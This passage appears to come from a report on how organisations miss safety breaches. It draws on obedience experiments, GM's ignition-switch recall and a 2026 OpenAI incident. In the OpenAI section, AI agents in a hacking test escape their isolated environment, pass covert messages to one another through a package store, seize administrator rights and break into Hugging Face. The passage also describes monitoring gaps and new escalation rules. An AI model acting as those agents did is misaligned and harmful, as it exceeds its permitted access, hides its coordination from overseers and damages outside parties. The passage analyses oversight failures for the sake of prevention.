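People may also not ask about something because it doesn't feel like their responsibility. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the early 1960s, an experimenter told participants to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers. The shocks were fake and the other person was an actor. In the standard version, 26 of 40 participants (65%) continued to 450 volts. In one variation, the participant did only a subsidiary task, such as reading out the questions, while someone secretly working for Milgram gave the shocks, and 37 of 40 (92.5%) stayed to the end.

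Wesley Kilham and Leon Mann found a similar gap in Australia in 1974. In their version, 54% of the participants who passed on the orders continued to the end, compared with 28% of those who gave the shocks themselves.

Critics, including Gina Perry, have used Milgram's own archive to show that many participants doubted the shocks were real and that the experimenter often departed from the script. This weakens the headline figure more than the comparison between the two versions, since it applies to both. A bigger problem with the comparison is that participants in the subsidiary role also watched somebody else obey, which may have encouraged them to go along. They also knew what was happening because they could hear the victim protest, so the experiment is about responsibility rather than missing information. It therefore fits an accidental breach less well than a tolerated one, where an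 engineer suspects something but is only approving the chips.

Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang (2007) studied people who could easily have learned the effect of their choices. Participants chose between $6 and $5 for themselves. When they could see that taking $6 would leave another player with $1 instead of $5, 74% took the $5. In a second version, there was an even chance that the other player's amounts were swapped, which would make taking $6 better for both. Participants could find out by clicking a button, at no cost, but 44% never clicked. Among those whose amounts had not been swapped, 63% took the $6, compared with 26% in the first version.

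A meta-analysis by Linh Vu and colleagues in 2023, covering 6,531 participants, found that 40% avoided this kind of information. Some may simply have been passive. When Zachary Grossman varied the design in 2014, 45% stayed ignorant if they had to click to learn the truth, 25% if they had to click either way, and only 3% if they had to click to avoid learning it. So people who don't look for an awkward fact will mostly accept it if it is shown to them. The stakes in these games were about a dollar, and an employee who asks an awkward question risks more. But the result suggests that the internal tools team would be much more likely to learn that testing was unfinished if the date appeared on the screen where it switches models.

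### General Motors' ignition switch

All of these tendencies seem to have been at work at General Motors, which took more than a decade to recall cars with a dangerous ignition switch. In the Chevrolet Cobalt and several related models, a knee or a heavy key ring could turn the key from Run to Accessory while the car was moving. The engine then stalled, the power steering and power brakes failed, and the airbags would not deploy in a crash.

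The switch's torque, the force needed to turn it, was too low. GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, gave the specification as 20 newton-centimetres, plus or minus 5, at a hearing recorded in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2014). McSwain Engineering's *General Motors Ignition Switch* (2014) gives 9.24 for a switch from the 2005 model year. Ray DeGiorgio, the engineer responsible for the part, approved the switch in 2002 knowing that its torque was well below the specification.

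GM's board hired the lawyer Anton Valukas to find out why the recall took so long. After his team interviewed more than 230 witnesses, Valukas (2014) told the Senate in *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* that GM's engineers had known about the stalling from the start but did not consider it a safety issue. The engineers who investigated it in 2004 and 2005 didn't realise that the airbags would not deploy when the key was in the Accessory position.

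GM therefore classed the fault as a customer convenience issue until about 2009, and that label determined who discussed it and what they asked. Committees compared the prices of possible fixes. A document list from the U.S. House of Representatives (2014) records that GM closed a 2004–2005 problem report because no solution offered an "acceptable business case".

GM was open with its dealers about the stalls. In February 2005 it sent them a notice that explained the low torque, mentioned the possible stall and suggested that customers take unessential items off their key chains. The next day, a committee of engineers from across the vehicle saw a presentation with two possible "Best Solutions", neither of which improved the switch itself (Valukas, 2014, *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company*). GM had put engineers from different systems on that committee so that they would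 recognise when a fault in one part affected another. But the fault reached them as a stalling problem, and they did not connect it to the airbags.

In April 2006 DeGiorgio approved a stronger switch but kept the old part number, which broke GM's protocol, according to Automotive News Europe's *Blame for switch from hell falls heavily on one GM engineer* (2014). Anyone who checked the parts list would have concluded that the 2005 and 2008 cars had the same switch. In the AI example, this would be like replacing checkpoint 41 with checkpoint 42 but keeping the name "assistant-next".

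From then on, different people at GM each knew something that the others needed, as Valukas's findings and the House hearing show:

| Who | What they had | What they were missing |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers handling complaints, 2004–2005 | The key slipped and the car stalled | The airbags would not deploy in Accessory |
| Warranty staff, June 2006 | An e-mail mentioning that the torque was now within specification | Any idea why that mattered |
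| Lawyers, from about 2007 | A state trooper's report on a fatal crash | Its contents, since only a legal assistant had opened the file |
| Safety investigators, from 2007 | Airbags had failed in older Cobalts, but crash data for later models looked much better | The switch had changed |
| Senior executives | Very little until the end of 2013 | That there was a safety defect at all |

ACC Docket, a magazine for in-house lawyers, reports that GM's legal department had separate groups for safety issues and product liability lawsuits, but both sent representatives to the committees that decided on settlements. Valukas found that people outside GM had connected the switch to the airbags as early as 2007.

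MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) recounts that an investigator noticed the airbag failures stopped after the 2007 model year and wondered whether the switch had changed. When a safety engineer asked DeGiorgio in 2009, he denied it, Fortune (2014) reports. The parts list showed no change either, so the investigation depended on his answer. DeGiorgio has since said that he does not remember authorising the change.

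In 2013, an expert outside GM found the answer by taking two switches apart and comparing them. The expert worked for the lawyer of a young woman's family, who were suing GM after she died in a Cobalt. The difference was easy to see. McSwain Engineering's slides show an internal plunger 3.95 millimetres high in a switch from August 2006 and 4.77 in one from March 2007. A new replacement switch took 17.57 newton-centimetres to turn, nearly twice the 2005 figure. GM could have made the same comparison at any time in the previous seven years. Even after the expert's finding, GM took another ten months to recall the car.

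Staff at GM's regulator also failed to follow up the possible link to the switch, even though a report the agency had commissioned spelled it out, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Report Details NHTSA Failures in GM Ignition Switch Recall*. Carmakers sent the agency early warning data in 23 broad categories, and the evidence on this defect was spread over "engine", "airbags" and "other".

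Valukas told the House committee that he had looked for people who knew they had a safety issue and took steps to conceal it, and had found none. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, disagreed, writing to him that his report amounted to "a corporate defense against criminal charges" and left out evidence that top management considered stalling a safety defect. Jennings and Trautman, in *Ethical Culture and Legal Liability*, also call the affair an elaborate cover-up. Valukas was not a complete outsider, since he chaired a law firm that already worked for GM (Insurance Journal, 2014).

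Both sides may be right about different years. In September 2015 prosecutors charged GM with concealing the defect from its regulator, and the company forfeited $900 million under an agreement that deferred the prosecution. The charge concerned the period from 2012, by which time some GM staff understood what the switch did. It is hard to explain the years before 2009 as concealment, because engineers were then describing the fault to dealers in writing. Jennings and Trautman report that more than 100 deaths had been attributed to the switch by the summer of 2015.

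Fear and habit also played a part. One employee told Valukas's team that he was reluctant to push hard on safety because he believed his predecessor had lost the job for doing so. Barra described the "GM nod", in which everyone in a meeting agrees to a plan and leaves with no intention of carrying it out. Another witness described the "GM salute", which meant crossing one's arms and pointing at others to show that the responsibility was theirs.

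### Would AI companies do better?

There are good reasons to expect better from an AI company than from GM. It has a few thousand employees, while GM had more than 200,000. Many of the AI company's employees chose the work partly because they worry about what AI could do, and they can ask hundreds of colleagues a question in a chat channel within a minute. An evaluator there would be very unlikely to dismiss widespread use of an untested model as a matter of convenience.

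But NASA had people who took safety seriously and a review process more demanding than most companies would tolerate. GM had alert employees too. In October 2005, one of them was driving a Chevrolet Impala home when she hit a pothole at 45 miles an hour and the car shut off. "I am thinking big recall," she wrote to colleagues, and she suggested a stronger switch, but GM didn't recall that model until June 2014. Alert employees also need a clue that something is wrong, and in the case of the mismatched checkpoint forms neither team had one.

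Chat channels help mainly because they leave a searchable record, so nobody has to rely on memory. They work best for someone who already has a question. The experiments give little reason to think that chat by itself makes people volunteer what only they know. A busy channel can also bury a message as thoroughly as NASA's paperwork did, and a fact can reach people to whom it means nothing, as GM's e-mail about the new torque did. Compartmentalization also limits who is in the channel. At OpenAI in 2026, staff raised warnings, but the warnings stayed in separate teams.

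The evidence is biased toward disasters. Researchers study Challenger and the Cobalt because they ended in deaths, and nobody commissions a report when an engineer asks the right question in time. These cases can show how silence comes about but not how common it is. The experiments can't show how common it is in a company either, because most of them studied strangers making a decision that was over within an hour. AI staff probably ask more often than GM's did, but they have less time. GM's mismatched switches were in cars for years, where anyone could have compared them, while the breach in the March example lasted only 16 days.

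## Warnings that stayed in separate teams at OpenAI in 2026

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, some of the AI agents under test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face. Staff had seen signs of trouble at least three times in the previous seven weeks. The leaders who handled the third and most serious occasion did not know what their colleagues had seen on the first two. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published on 26 August, dates each occasion, so readers can trace the information between groups and see where it stopped.

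This incident resembles a divided breach only in that the facts were spread among people who didn't compare them. OpenAI did not deliberately breach a safety commitment. It did not want its agents on the internet, and it ran the tests partly to decide what safeguards its models would need before release. Europe's incident-reporting rules may not cover the model that did most of the work, which OpenAI used only internally, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

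Almost everything public about who knew what comes from OpenAI. Three investigators from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research spent a total of six days at the company. But their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is about the agents, and the investigation period began on 26 June, a month after the first sighting.

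### From the first sighting to the restart

Since 12 May, agents in training had been leaving one another notes in a store of software packages that OpenAI provided for installing programs. By 26 May, some had also found a way onto the internet. Around that date, a team inside OpenAI saw an agent using the store as a message board, as well as instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI has not named the team or explained what it did next.

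On 27 June, a security tool flagged a scan for open connections on OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. They also worked out that the agents were using the package store to leave messages for each other and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

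Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that these responders had heard about the May sighting. If they had known that the same behaviour had appeared a month earlier, during training, it would have looked more like a tendency of the models than a quirk of one test. They also seem to have missed that agents had gained administrator rights over the package store the day before, since responders found the evidence of this only on 5 July.

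Late on 4 July, the agents used the package store so heavily that it crashed. While restoring it the next day, responders noticed unusual activity, opened a security incident and found unauthorised accounts and signs that someone had taken administrator-level control. They took the store offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the route to administrator rights. A rebuilt version was running about five and a half hours after they opened the incident. On 6 July, OpenAI reported the flaw to the software's maker.

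This was quick security work, but the leaders in charge did not know about the message board or grasp the significance of agents communicating with one another, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, has said publicly that the company's responders did not know about the agents' covert communications at that point and were working from a very different theory. The rebuild wiped the message board from the live system, but OpenAI had kept a copy of the old storage, so the messages were presumably still there.

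The leaders thought the problem was a flaw in one piece of software, and they fixed it. Had they known the missing fact, they would have seen that the models had learned to look for ways to reach each other, which fixing that software did not change.

OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July. By the end of 8 July, agents were back on the internet and had built a second message board. OpenAI notes that these agents had been in training while the first board existed. The break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July, 46 days after 26 May and 14 days after the on-call staff let the test continue. By the time it ended on 13 July, the agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories.

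### Two companies with half the evidence each

According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and blamed autonomous AI agents. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected its own data. By then some people at OpenAI knew that agents in a hacking test had been moving around the company's network, and others knew that AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, but either nobody knew both facts or nobody connected them.

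On 19 July, another alert came in about unusual use of credentials connected to the package store. Investigators traced it to ExploitGym, as the responders had done on 27 June, but this time OpenAI stopped the test. The investigators still saw no connection with Hugging Face.

On 20 July, OpenAI and Hugging Face discovered, more or less by accident, that they were probably investigating the same event. OpenAI's responders found login credentials for Hugging Face among files that the agents had saved on an outside storage service, and they contacted the company so that it could cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials while dealing with its own attack. Its investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account. OpenAI's list of what its agents had collected matched Hugging Face's list of what an attacker had taken.

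Even with the whole company working on the response, OpenAI had trouble finding every copy of the model. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work involving the model's family was shut down. On 29 July, they shut down another checkpoint from that family, a little-used one they had overlooked.

### Structure or judgement

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company "missed and failed to act on" several warning signs. Missing a sign is a different failing from not acting on it. Better communication channels between teams would help if the company's structure kept the facts in separate teams, but not if people had enough information and chose not to pass it on.

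OpenAI's own explanation is closer to the first. The company says that the behaviour of AI agents does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that it can take specialists from several teams to recognise it. This is plausible, because AI developers constantly deal with agents that cheat on their training tasks, and a research team may have seen the May sighting as one more case to patch. The July responders were looking at an intrusion. General Motors had a similar difficulty when it classified engine stalling as a customer convenience issue, and nobody handling it considered the effect on airbags.

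The monitoring was also divided. Before the incident, OpenAI's automated monitors read its models' written reasoning in many training runs and in most internal coding work, but not in these evaluations. When the company later searched the records of one of the training runs behind the main model, it found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication, such as passing data to other agents, had risen sharply as training went on. A team that saw one agent in May could not have seen that trend, although, as with NASA's O-rings, the organisation already had the data that showed it.

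Staff repeatedly saw agents communicating and neither stopped them nor told the people in charge, which Zvi Mowshowitz considers the biggest and most alarming failure of the affair. He could understand if they had missed it, but they noticed and carried on. He guesses that they looked at how much harm the agents had done so far, which was little, when they should have asked what the behaviour implied about the models.

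The events of 27 June support him. The responders knew about the message board, knew that agents were using the package store to get further into the network, and knew which test was responsible. They needed nothing from another team to see that agents were outside the limits OpenAI had set. The leaders of the July response also had considerable evidence, even without the messages. Somebody had taken control of a system the tests relied on, and the tests were running again two days later.

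There is also evidence of pressure from executives. Months before the break-in, two employees e-mailed top executives to say that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing, according to a New York Times story carried in Business Standard, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. The newspaper saw the messages, but it relied on the employees, who spoke anonymously, for the claim that no extra safeguards followed. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns, according to 杨's Chinese summary of the story, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026).

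These e-mails concerned monitoring in general, so they don't show that any executive knew about the message board. But the May sighting would have given the executives a specific incident to connect to their general worry. Without one, such a worry is easy to set aside when a launch is due. The team that saw the agent may not have known that anyone senior had been warned about such things.

ExploitGym requires models to hack, so once the on-call staff had traced a suspicious scan to it, they may have felt that this explained the scan. How much they are to blame depends partly on how many such alerts they handled in a normal week, which OpenAI has not disclosed. Letting the test run was a bad decision if there were only three, but if there were three hundred, nearly all harmless, more of the fault lies with whoever left them to sort the alerts without a rule for which ones they had to escalate.

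OpenAI seems undecided about how much to concede. In its technical report, it wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In a blog post published the same day, it replaced "could" with "should", admitting that a person or procedure fell short.

Team structure does not explain the June decision very well, and judgement alone does not explain the July restart. The leaders who approved repairs to the package store in July did not know the most important fact about it. The two decisions are connected: when the June responders decided that the message board was no reason to stop, they or someone above them also left the July leaders to find out about it for themselves. The next person to review a decision to keep a test running can reverse it, but only if they are told what it was about. OpenAI's report does not include two documents that would help greatly to settle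 the dispute, namely the instructions that on-call staff were following on 27 June and the notes they left, with a record of who could read them.

The case gives little reason to expect that employees would piece together a breach of a safety commitment. Agents on the internet without permission are alarming, yet knowledge of them apparently failed to reach the July leaders in 40 days. The date an evaluation ended is not alarming, so it seems even less likely to be passed on unprompted. On the other hand, an alert has to compete with other alerts, and staff who knew that the company had made a public promise might take more trouble over it. The incident is a poor guide to how employees would behave if a manager wanted the facts kept apart, since there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI did. It is also weak evidence about the effects of tenting, because OpenAI does not blame restrictions on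 access for the missed warnings, even though only a small number of employees used the model that drove the attack.

### OpenAI's new rules for escalation

OpenAI's response deals with both problems, at least on paper. In August it said it was adding a procedure for misaligned behaviour to its existing plan for AI safety incidents, with four main parts:

- **Severity triggers.** A list will set out which behaviours staff must escalate and what response each level of severity requires. It will include attempts to get round boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents.
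- **A route for reports.** The procedure will cover what employees notice as well as what automated monitors flag.
- **Named owners.** The plan will specify which teams, including security and safety staff, must take part in the response.
- **Decision rights.** It will settle who can pause or end an activity, isolate a system, notify outsiders who are affected, and approve a restart.

The triggers matter most for the events of May. The team that noticed the agent saw both of these behaviours, so such a rule would have required it to report them whether or not it found them worrying. Decision rights matter more for June and July. On 27 June the on-call staff "advised" that the test could go on, and it is unclear from OpenAI's account whether anyone with the authority to make that decision ever did. Under the new arrangement, a named person would also have to approve a restart like the one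 on 7 July.

The 30-minute rule for the most severe alerts reverses what happens when staff are unsure. In June, the test continued because the responders saw no need to stop it. Under the August rule, if the system had graded the alert as severe enough, they would have had to pause the test because agents really were scanning the network, so they could not have shown that the alert was false.

Pausing too often wastes work, but even a small chance of a break-in can justify a pause. Suppose that a pause delays work by one day, and that a break-in it would have prevented delays work by 30 days. Pausing is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a break-in is above 1 in 30, or about 3%. Thirty days is a reasonable estimate, since OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August, more than a month after the discovery. The estimate also excludes the harm to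 Hugging Face. A responder with a launch date to meet feels the lost day much more than a 3% chance of something worse, which is a good reason to set the rule in advance.

OpenAI also wants the system to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity, and it is building tools to stop one type of test across the whole company and to end a test automatically if nobody answers. The company says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That warning would have been valuable, though it is easier to build a monitor that catches an incident after studying it. OpenAI employees had seen the agents misbehaving more than six weeks before the break-in, so earlier detection would have helped little without a duty to act on it.

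When OpenAI announced these changes, the expanded monitoring already covered some work, but the company was still "developing" the severity triggers and had not yet specified which teams must respond. Its internal safety advisory group and a committee of its board have reviewed the changes.

The new procedure also relies on employees being willing to report what they see. According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, OpenAI dismissed three safety staff around the start of October, two of whom had worked on the investigation. The dismissed staff wrote that the firings were making colleagues afraid to speak up, while OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information.

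## Which records, put together, would reveal a breach

Most of the facts in these cases were already on record. OpenAI had stored the agents' messages, General Motors had its crash data, and the invented company had the date of every test and every switch to a new model. But the kind of routine comparison that would catch the mismatched checkpoint forms is practical only if the company links its records.

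### Five linked tables

A combined record links a company's logs of computing, models, evaluations, use and approvals so that staff can search them together. Five tables would do, and none needs more than a few columns:

| Table | One row for each | Main columns |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | Job on the company's chips | Run number, purpose, dates, FLOP |
| Checkpoints | Saved version of a model | Checkpoint number, run that made it, parent checkpoint, run that generated its training data |
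| Evaluations | Round of testing | Checkpoint number, start date, end date |
| Use | Tool that runs on a model inside the company | Checkpoint number, date of first use, number of users |
| Approvals | Decision to allow something | Run or checkpoint number, what the decision allows, date |

The run number links each run to its checkpoints, and the checkpoint number links each checkpoint to its evaluations, use and approvals. These links break if the tools team writes "assistant-next" for the model that the evaluation team calls "41", or if two different models share a number, as GM's two ignition switches did.

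A hash is a more reliable label than a name. It is a short code calculated from a file's contents, so identical files always have the same hash, and changing a single weight almost certainly produces a different one. If teams record the hash, their records can be matched even when they call the model by different names. However, engineers often convert a model to a more compact number format before deploying it, which changes the hash even though the model behaves almost identically. The company would need to log the converted version as a new checkpoint, with the original as its parent.

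The checkpoints table needs separate columns for the parent and the data because their computing is counted differently. If a checkpoint starts from the weights of another, all the computing behind the parent counts toward the new checkpoint's total. If an older model only wrote practice problems for a new one, the European guidelines count the computing that produced the problems but not the older model's own training. A single "derived from" column would mix the two cases and make the total too high or too low.

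These tables contain no weights, training methods or test results, but the FLOP figures are sensitive enough that a company would restrict who can search all five.

### A small example

The invented company has now made two promises. Its safety committee must approve any training beyond 10²⁶ FLOP, and staff will use a checkpoint only after the company has finished testing it and a director has approved its use. The company counts compute by the European rules. These are its records for the first half of a year.

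Runs:

| Run | Purpose | Dates | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Pretraining | 5 January–22 March | 5.2 × 10²⁵ |
| R2 | Generating synthetic data | 23 March–12 April | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |
| R3 | Reinforcement learning | 13 April–10 May | 2.0 × 10²⁵ |
| R4 | Reinforcement learning | 11 May–7 June | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| R5 | Fixing a fault in code review | 23 June | 2 × 10²² |

Checkpoints:

| Checkpoint | Made by | Parent | Data from |
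|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | R1 | None | – |
| C2 | R3 | C1 | R2 |
| C3 | R4 | C2 | R2 |
| C4 | R5 | C3 | – |

Evaluations:

| Checkpoint | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| C2 | 11 May | 24 May |
| C3 | 8 June | 21 June |

Use:

| Tool | Checkpoint | First use | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code reviewer | C2 | 26 May | 900 |
| Research agent | C3 | 15 June | 60 |
| Code reviewer | C4 | 24 June | 900 |

Approvals:

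| Date | What the director approved |
|---|---|
| 25 May | Using C2 in the code reviewer |
| 22 June | Using C3 in the research agent |
| 23 June | Using C4 in the code reviewer |

The company has broken both promises, the second one twice, but a manager who inspected any one of these tables alone would find nothing wrong. The largest run used 52% of the limit, both rounds of testing took the planned two weeks, and a director signed for every tool.

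### Four questions to ask of the tables

**How much computing went into a checkpoint and its ancestors?** To find the total for C3, an analyst works backwards. R4 made C3 from C2, R3 made C2 from C1, and R1 trained C1 from scratch. Both reinforcement learning runs used data from R2, so the analyst includes R2 but counts it only once. The total is (5.2 + 1.5 + 2.0 + 2.1) × 10²⁵ = 1.08 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If R4 used its chips at a steady rate, the total passed 10²⁶ FLOP around 28 May. The approvals table has no decision by the safety committee, presumably because nobody told the committee that a decision was needed.

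This calculation depends on accurate ancestry records. Suppose an engineer copies C2 to another cluster, where the software registers it as a new model, and C3's row ends up with no parent. The total for C3 then falls to 3.6 × 10²⁵, a third of the true figure. An analyst can spot the mistake by listing every checkpoint without a parent and checking that a pretraining run made it. Reinforcement learning has to start from an existing model, so a checkpoint from R4 must have had a parent. The check is less useful when another company trained and released the parent, because the analyst may find no reliable FLOP figure for it.

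**Did anyone use the checkpoint before its testing ended?** For each row of the use table, the analyst looks up the evaluation of the same checkpoint and compares the date use began with the date testing ended. C2's testing ended on 24 May and staff began using it on 26 May, which complies with the second promise. Staff began using C3 on 15 June, six days before its testing ended, which breaks that promise.

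The 60 people with the research agent might have been testers, like the first 40 engineers in March, so the use table should record the purpose as well as the tool. "Ended" is also vague, since it could mean the last test or the report on it, which could come a week later. The use table also misses anyone who loads a checkpoint without going through a logged tool.

**Is the checkpoint in use the one that the company tested?** C4 has 900 users but no row in the evaluations table, so the company did not test it separately. The company could reasonably argue that C3's tests cover C4, because C4 is C3 with a small repair and R5 added only 0.02% to the total computing. But computing is a poor measure of how much a model has changed, since a little extra training can remove its safeguards. The tables cannot show whether C4 needed its own tests unless the company has a written rule about how much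 a model may change before earlier tests no longer apply.

**Did each approval come before the act?** The research agent had already been running on C3 for a week when the director approved that use on 22 June, the day after testing ended. Someone who read only the approval entry would see nothing wrong. There is also a real allegation of this kind. According to NeuronFeed, a small news site, former OpenAI researcher Rosie Campbell testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 in India through Bing before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. A table of use inside OpenAI would have missed that deployment, so the table needs to include partners' use too.

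Approval dates are also the easiest to alter, because a signature leaves few other traces. Linked tables give some protection, since a changed date tends to conflict with another. If the entry for C3 were changed to 14 June, the approval would come before the act, but also a week before the end of testing, which the company had promised to finish first. Logs that software writes automatically and sends at once to storage nobody can edit are stronger evidence than a form filled in later. Copies held by another organisation are better still. If a company rents its chips, for example, the cloud provider bills it for every hour they run and keeps its own record of those hours.

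### Checking the record against the chips

The answers to all four questions would omit any run that nobody logged. Baker and colleagues describe a way to look for such runs, called compute accounting. A reviewer estimates how much computing a company's chips could have done, subtracts the computing used by the runs the company has declared, and asks what accounts for the difference. A company could use the same method on itself.

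The total comes from the multiplication that infrastructure staff can use for a single run, applied to all the company's chips. The least certain factor is utilisation, the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other, so it is well below 100%. Take 10,000 chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% utilisation for 30 days, which is 2,592,000 seconds. Then

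10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

If the declared runs add up to 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP is unexplained. That is nearly a third of the total, or as much as 3,250 of the chips could have done in the month.

A reviewer who found this gap should ask about it but not accuse anyone yet, because the 40% utilisation figure is a guess. There would be no gap if average utilisation had been 27%. Baker and colleagues note that utilisation can be anywhere from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. Training often reaches about 50%, but chips used to run a model for users may achieve far less. If 7,000 of the chips trained models at 40% utilisation while the other 3,000 served staff and customers at 5%, the true total would be about 7.6 × 10²⁴, and most of the gap would disappear.

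Other innocent explanations are that machines break, runs fail and restart from the last checkpoint, and researchers run hundreds of small experiments that they may not think of as training. For compute accounting, the runs table has to include all of this, even though the European rules leave failed experiments out of a model's total. The "purpose" column allows one table to be used for both calculations.

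The declared figures may be wrong as well. If the declared 7 × 10²⁴ is 30% too low, an error the European guidelines would accept, the true figure is 10²⁵ and almost nothing is missing. Two correct figures for the same run can also differ, because during training chips often recalculate an intermediate result, which is quicker than fetching it from memory. A researcher who works out the run's FLOP from the model's size will leave out these repeated operations, while one who works from the chips' activity may include them.

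Baker and colleagues set out three ways to make the comparison, which deal with this uncertainty differently:

- The reviewer can count the hours for which chips were active and assume that the declared work ran efficiently.
- The reviewer can estimate operations from physical measurements, chiefly the power that the chips draw. This requires knowing how much computing a chip gets from each unit of energy, which varies with the task, the temperature and the chip's age.
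- The reviewer can look for a pattern over time, such as the rise and fall of power draw, that matches the declared work.

Assuming high efficiency makes it harder to hide a run by claiming that the chips were slow, but it also makes honest companies look worse. If the reviewer in the example assumed 50% utilisation instead of 40%, the unexplained amount would rise from about 3 × 10²⁴ to 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, even though the company had done nothing different. Baker and colleagues suggest helping honest companies run their chips more efficiently. That seems like more work than an internal audit needs, because a company's own reviewer can usually ask the infrastructure team what was running.

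The same percentage error matters more at a larger company, so this method becomes less reassuring as companies grow, unless the measurements improve. In the example, the whole gap is about a thirtieth of the computing needed to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. A company with 500,000 such chips could do about 5.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a month. A reviewer who accounted for 95% of that each month, which would be impressive, would still miss enough computing over four months to train a model to 10²⁶ FLOP.

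Compute accounting also doesn't help detect the early use of C3. Sixty researchers sending questions to a model need very little computing, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that small deployments could go unnoticed within the margin of error. A reviewer can use compute accounting to check whether the runs table is complete, but not to find out when an evaluation ended.

A model's capabilities can also hint at computing missing from the records. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with a hypothetical international ban on some AI research, including testing models for unexplained capability gains. If C3 turned out to be far better than its recorded training would predict, the record might be missing a run. Researchers might also have found a better method, as they often do in this field, so the result would only be a reason to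 check the logs again. Such tests also wouldn't help much with small projects. Scher cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with roughly 10²¹ FLOP or less, which is a ten-thousandth of the monthly total in the example.

### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power

In *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), OpenAI announced a new team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to that problem, a promise its own staff struggled to check.

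OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders had resigned. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, then reported that the team had never received anything close to 20%, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work. The team's share of the company's quarterly computing budgets was far smaller than the promise implied. Researchers could ask for extra chips between budgets, but senior managers routinely turned the team down. Jan Leike, one of its leaders, wrote on leaving that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

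Members of the team knew what they had asked for and what they had received. To show that the company had broken its promise, they also needed to know how much computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, how much of it other teams were using on the same problem, and when the 20% was due. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had given the team a clear way to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each year, or 1% or 2% at first and most of it in the fourth year.

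The difference is large. Suppose a company has secured 10,000 chips, and the team has 200 of them at the end of the first year.

| Reading of the promise | Chips due in the first year | The team's 200 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 20% in each of four years | 2,000 | A tenth of what the company owed |
| 5% in each of four years | 500 | Less than half |
| 1% in each of three years, then 17% | 100 | Twice as much as promised |

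The five tables would not have settled this either. If the runs table had a column for the team, an analyst could use it to add up the computing that each team used. But the promise concerned computing that OpenAI had *secured*, which would be recorded in contracts with chip suppliers and cloud companies. A log of runs does not include chips that a company has ordered but not yet switched on.

Still, Kahn's sources were confident that the team had got nowhere near 20%, so some of them must have had a rough idea of the total. A rough idea is enough when the shortfall is big. In April 2026 the New Yorker put the team's share at about 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew. No sensible estimate of the total would raise that share to 20%. A team with 15% would have had a much harder time making its case, because a different estimate of the total could conceivably bring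 its share to 20%.

OpenAI did not reply to Kahn's request for comment, but that summer it answered a letter from a group of US senators, which the Office of Senator Schatz published. The senators had asked whether OpenAI would keep the promise and, if not, what percentage of its computing went to safety research. OpenAI replied that it would continue to uphold the commitment over multiple years, NDTV reported. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on 1 August 2024 that the 20% was for safety efforts "across the entire company". On this account, a small share for one team would not by itself show a breach.

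The original announcement partly supports him. In it, OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but said it expected many teams to contribute. However, OpenAI dedicated the computing to aligning superintelligence, which is narrower than safety. It also said the team's work was in addition to existing work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT. If that product work counts towards the 20%, OpenAI has made the promise much easier to keep.

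Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* quotes another defence, made in 2026 by an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon". The employee said that the alignment team still exists and is one of the company's largest research programmes and one of those with the most computing power. Mowshowitz accepts that OpenAI does a good deal of alignment work, but does not believe it has honoured its commitments in this area.

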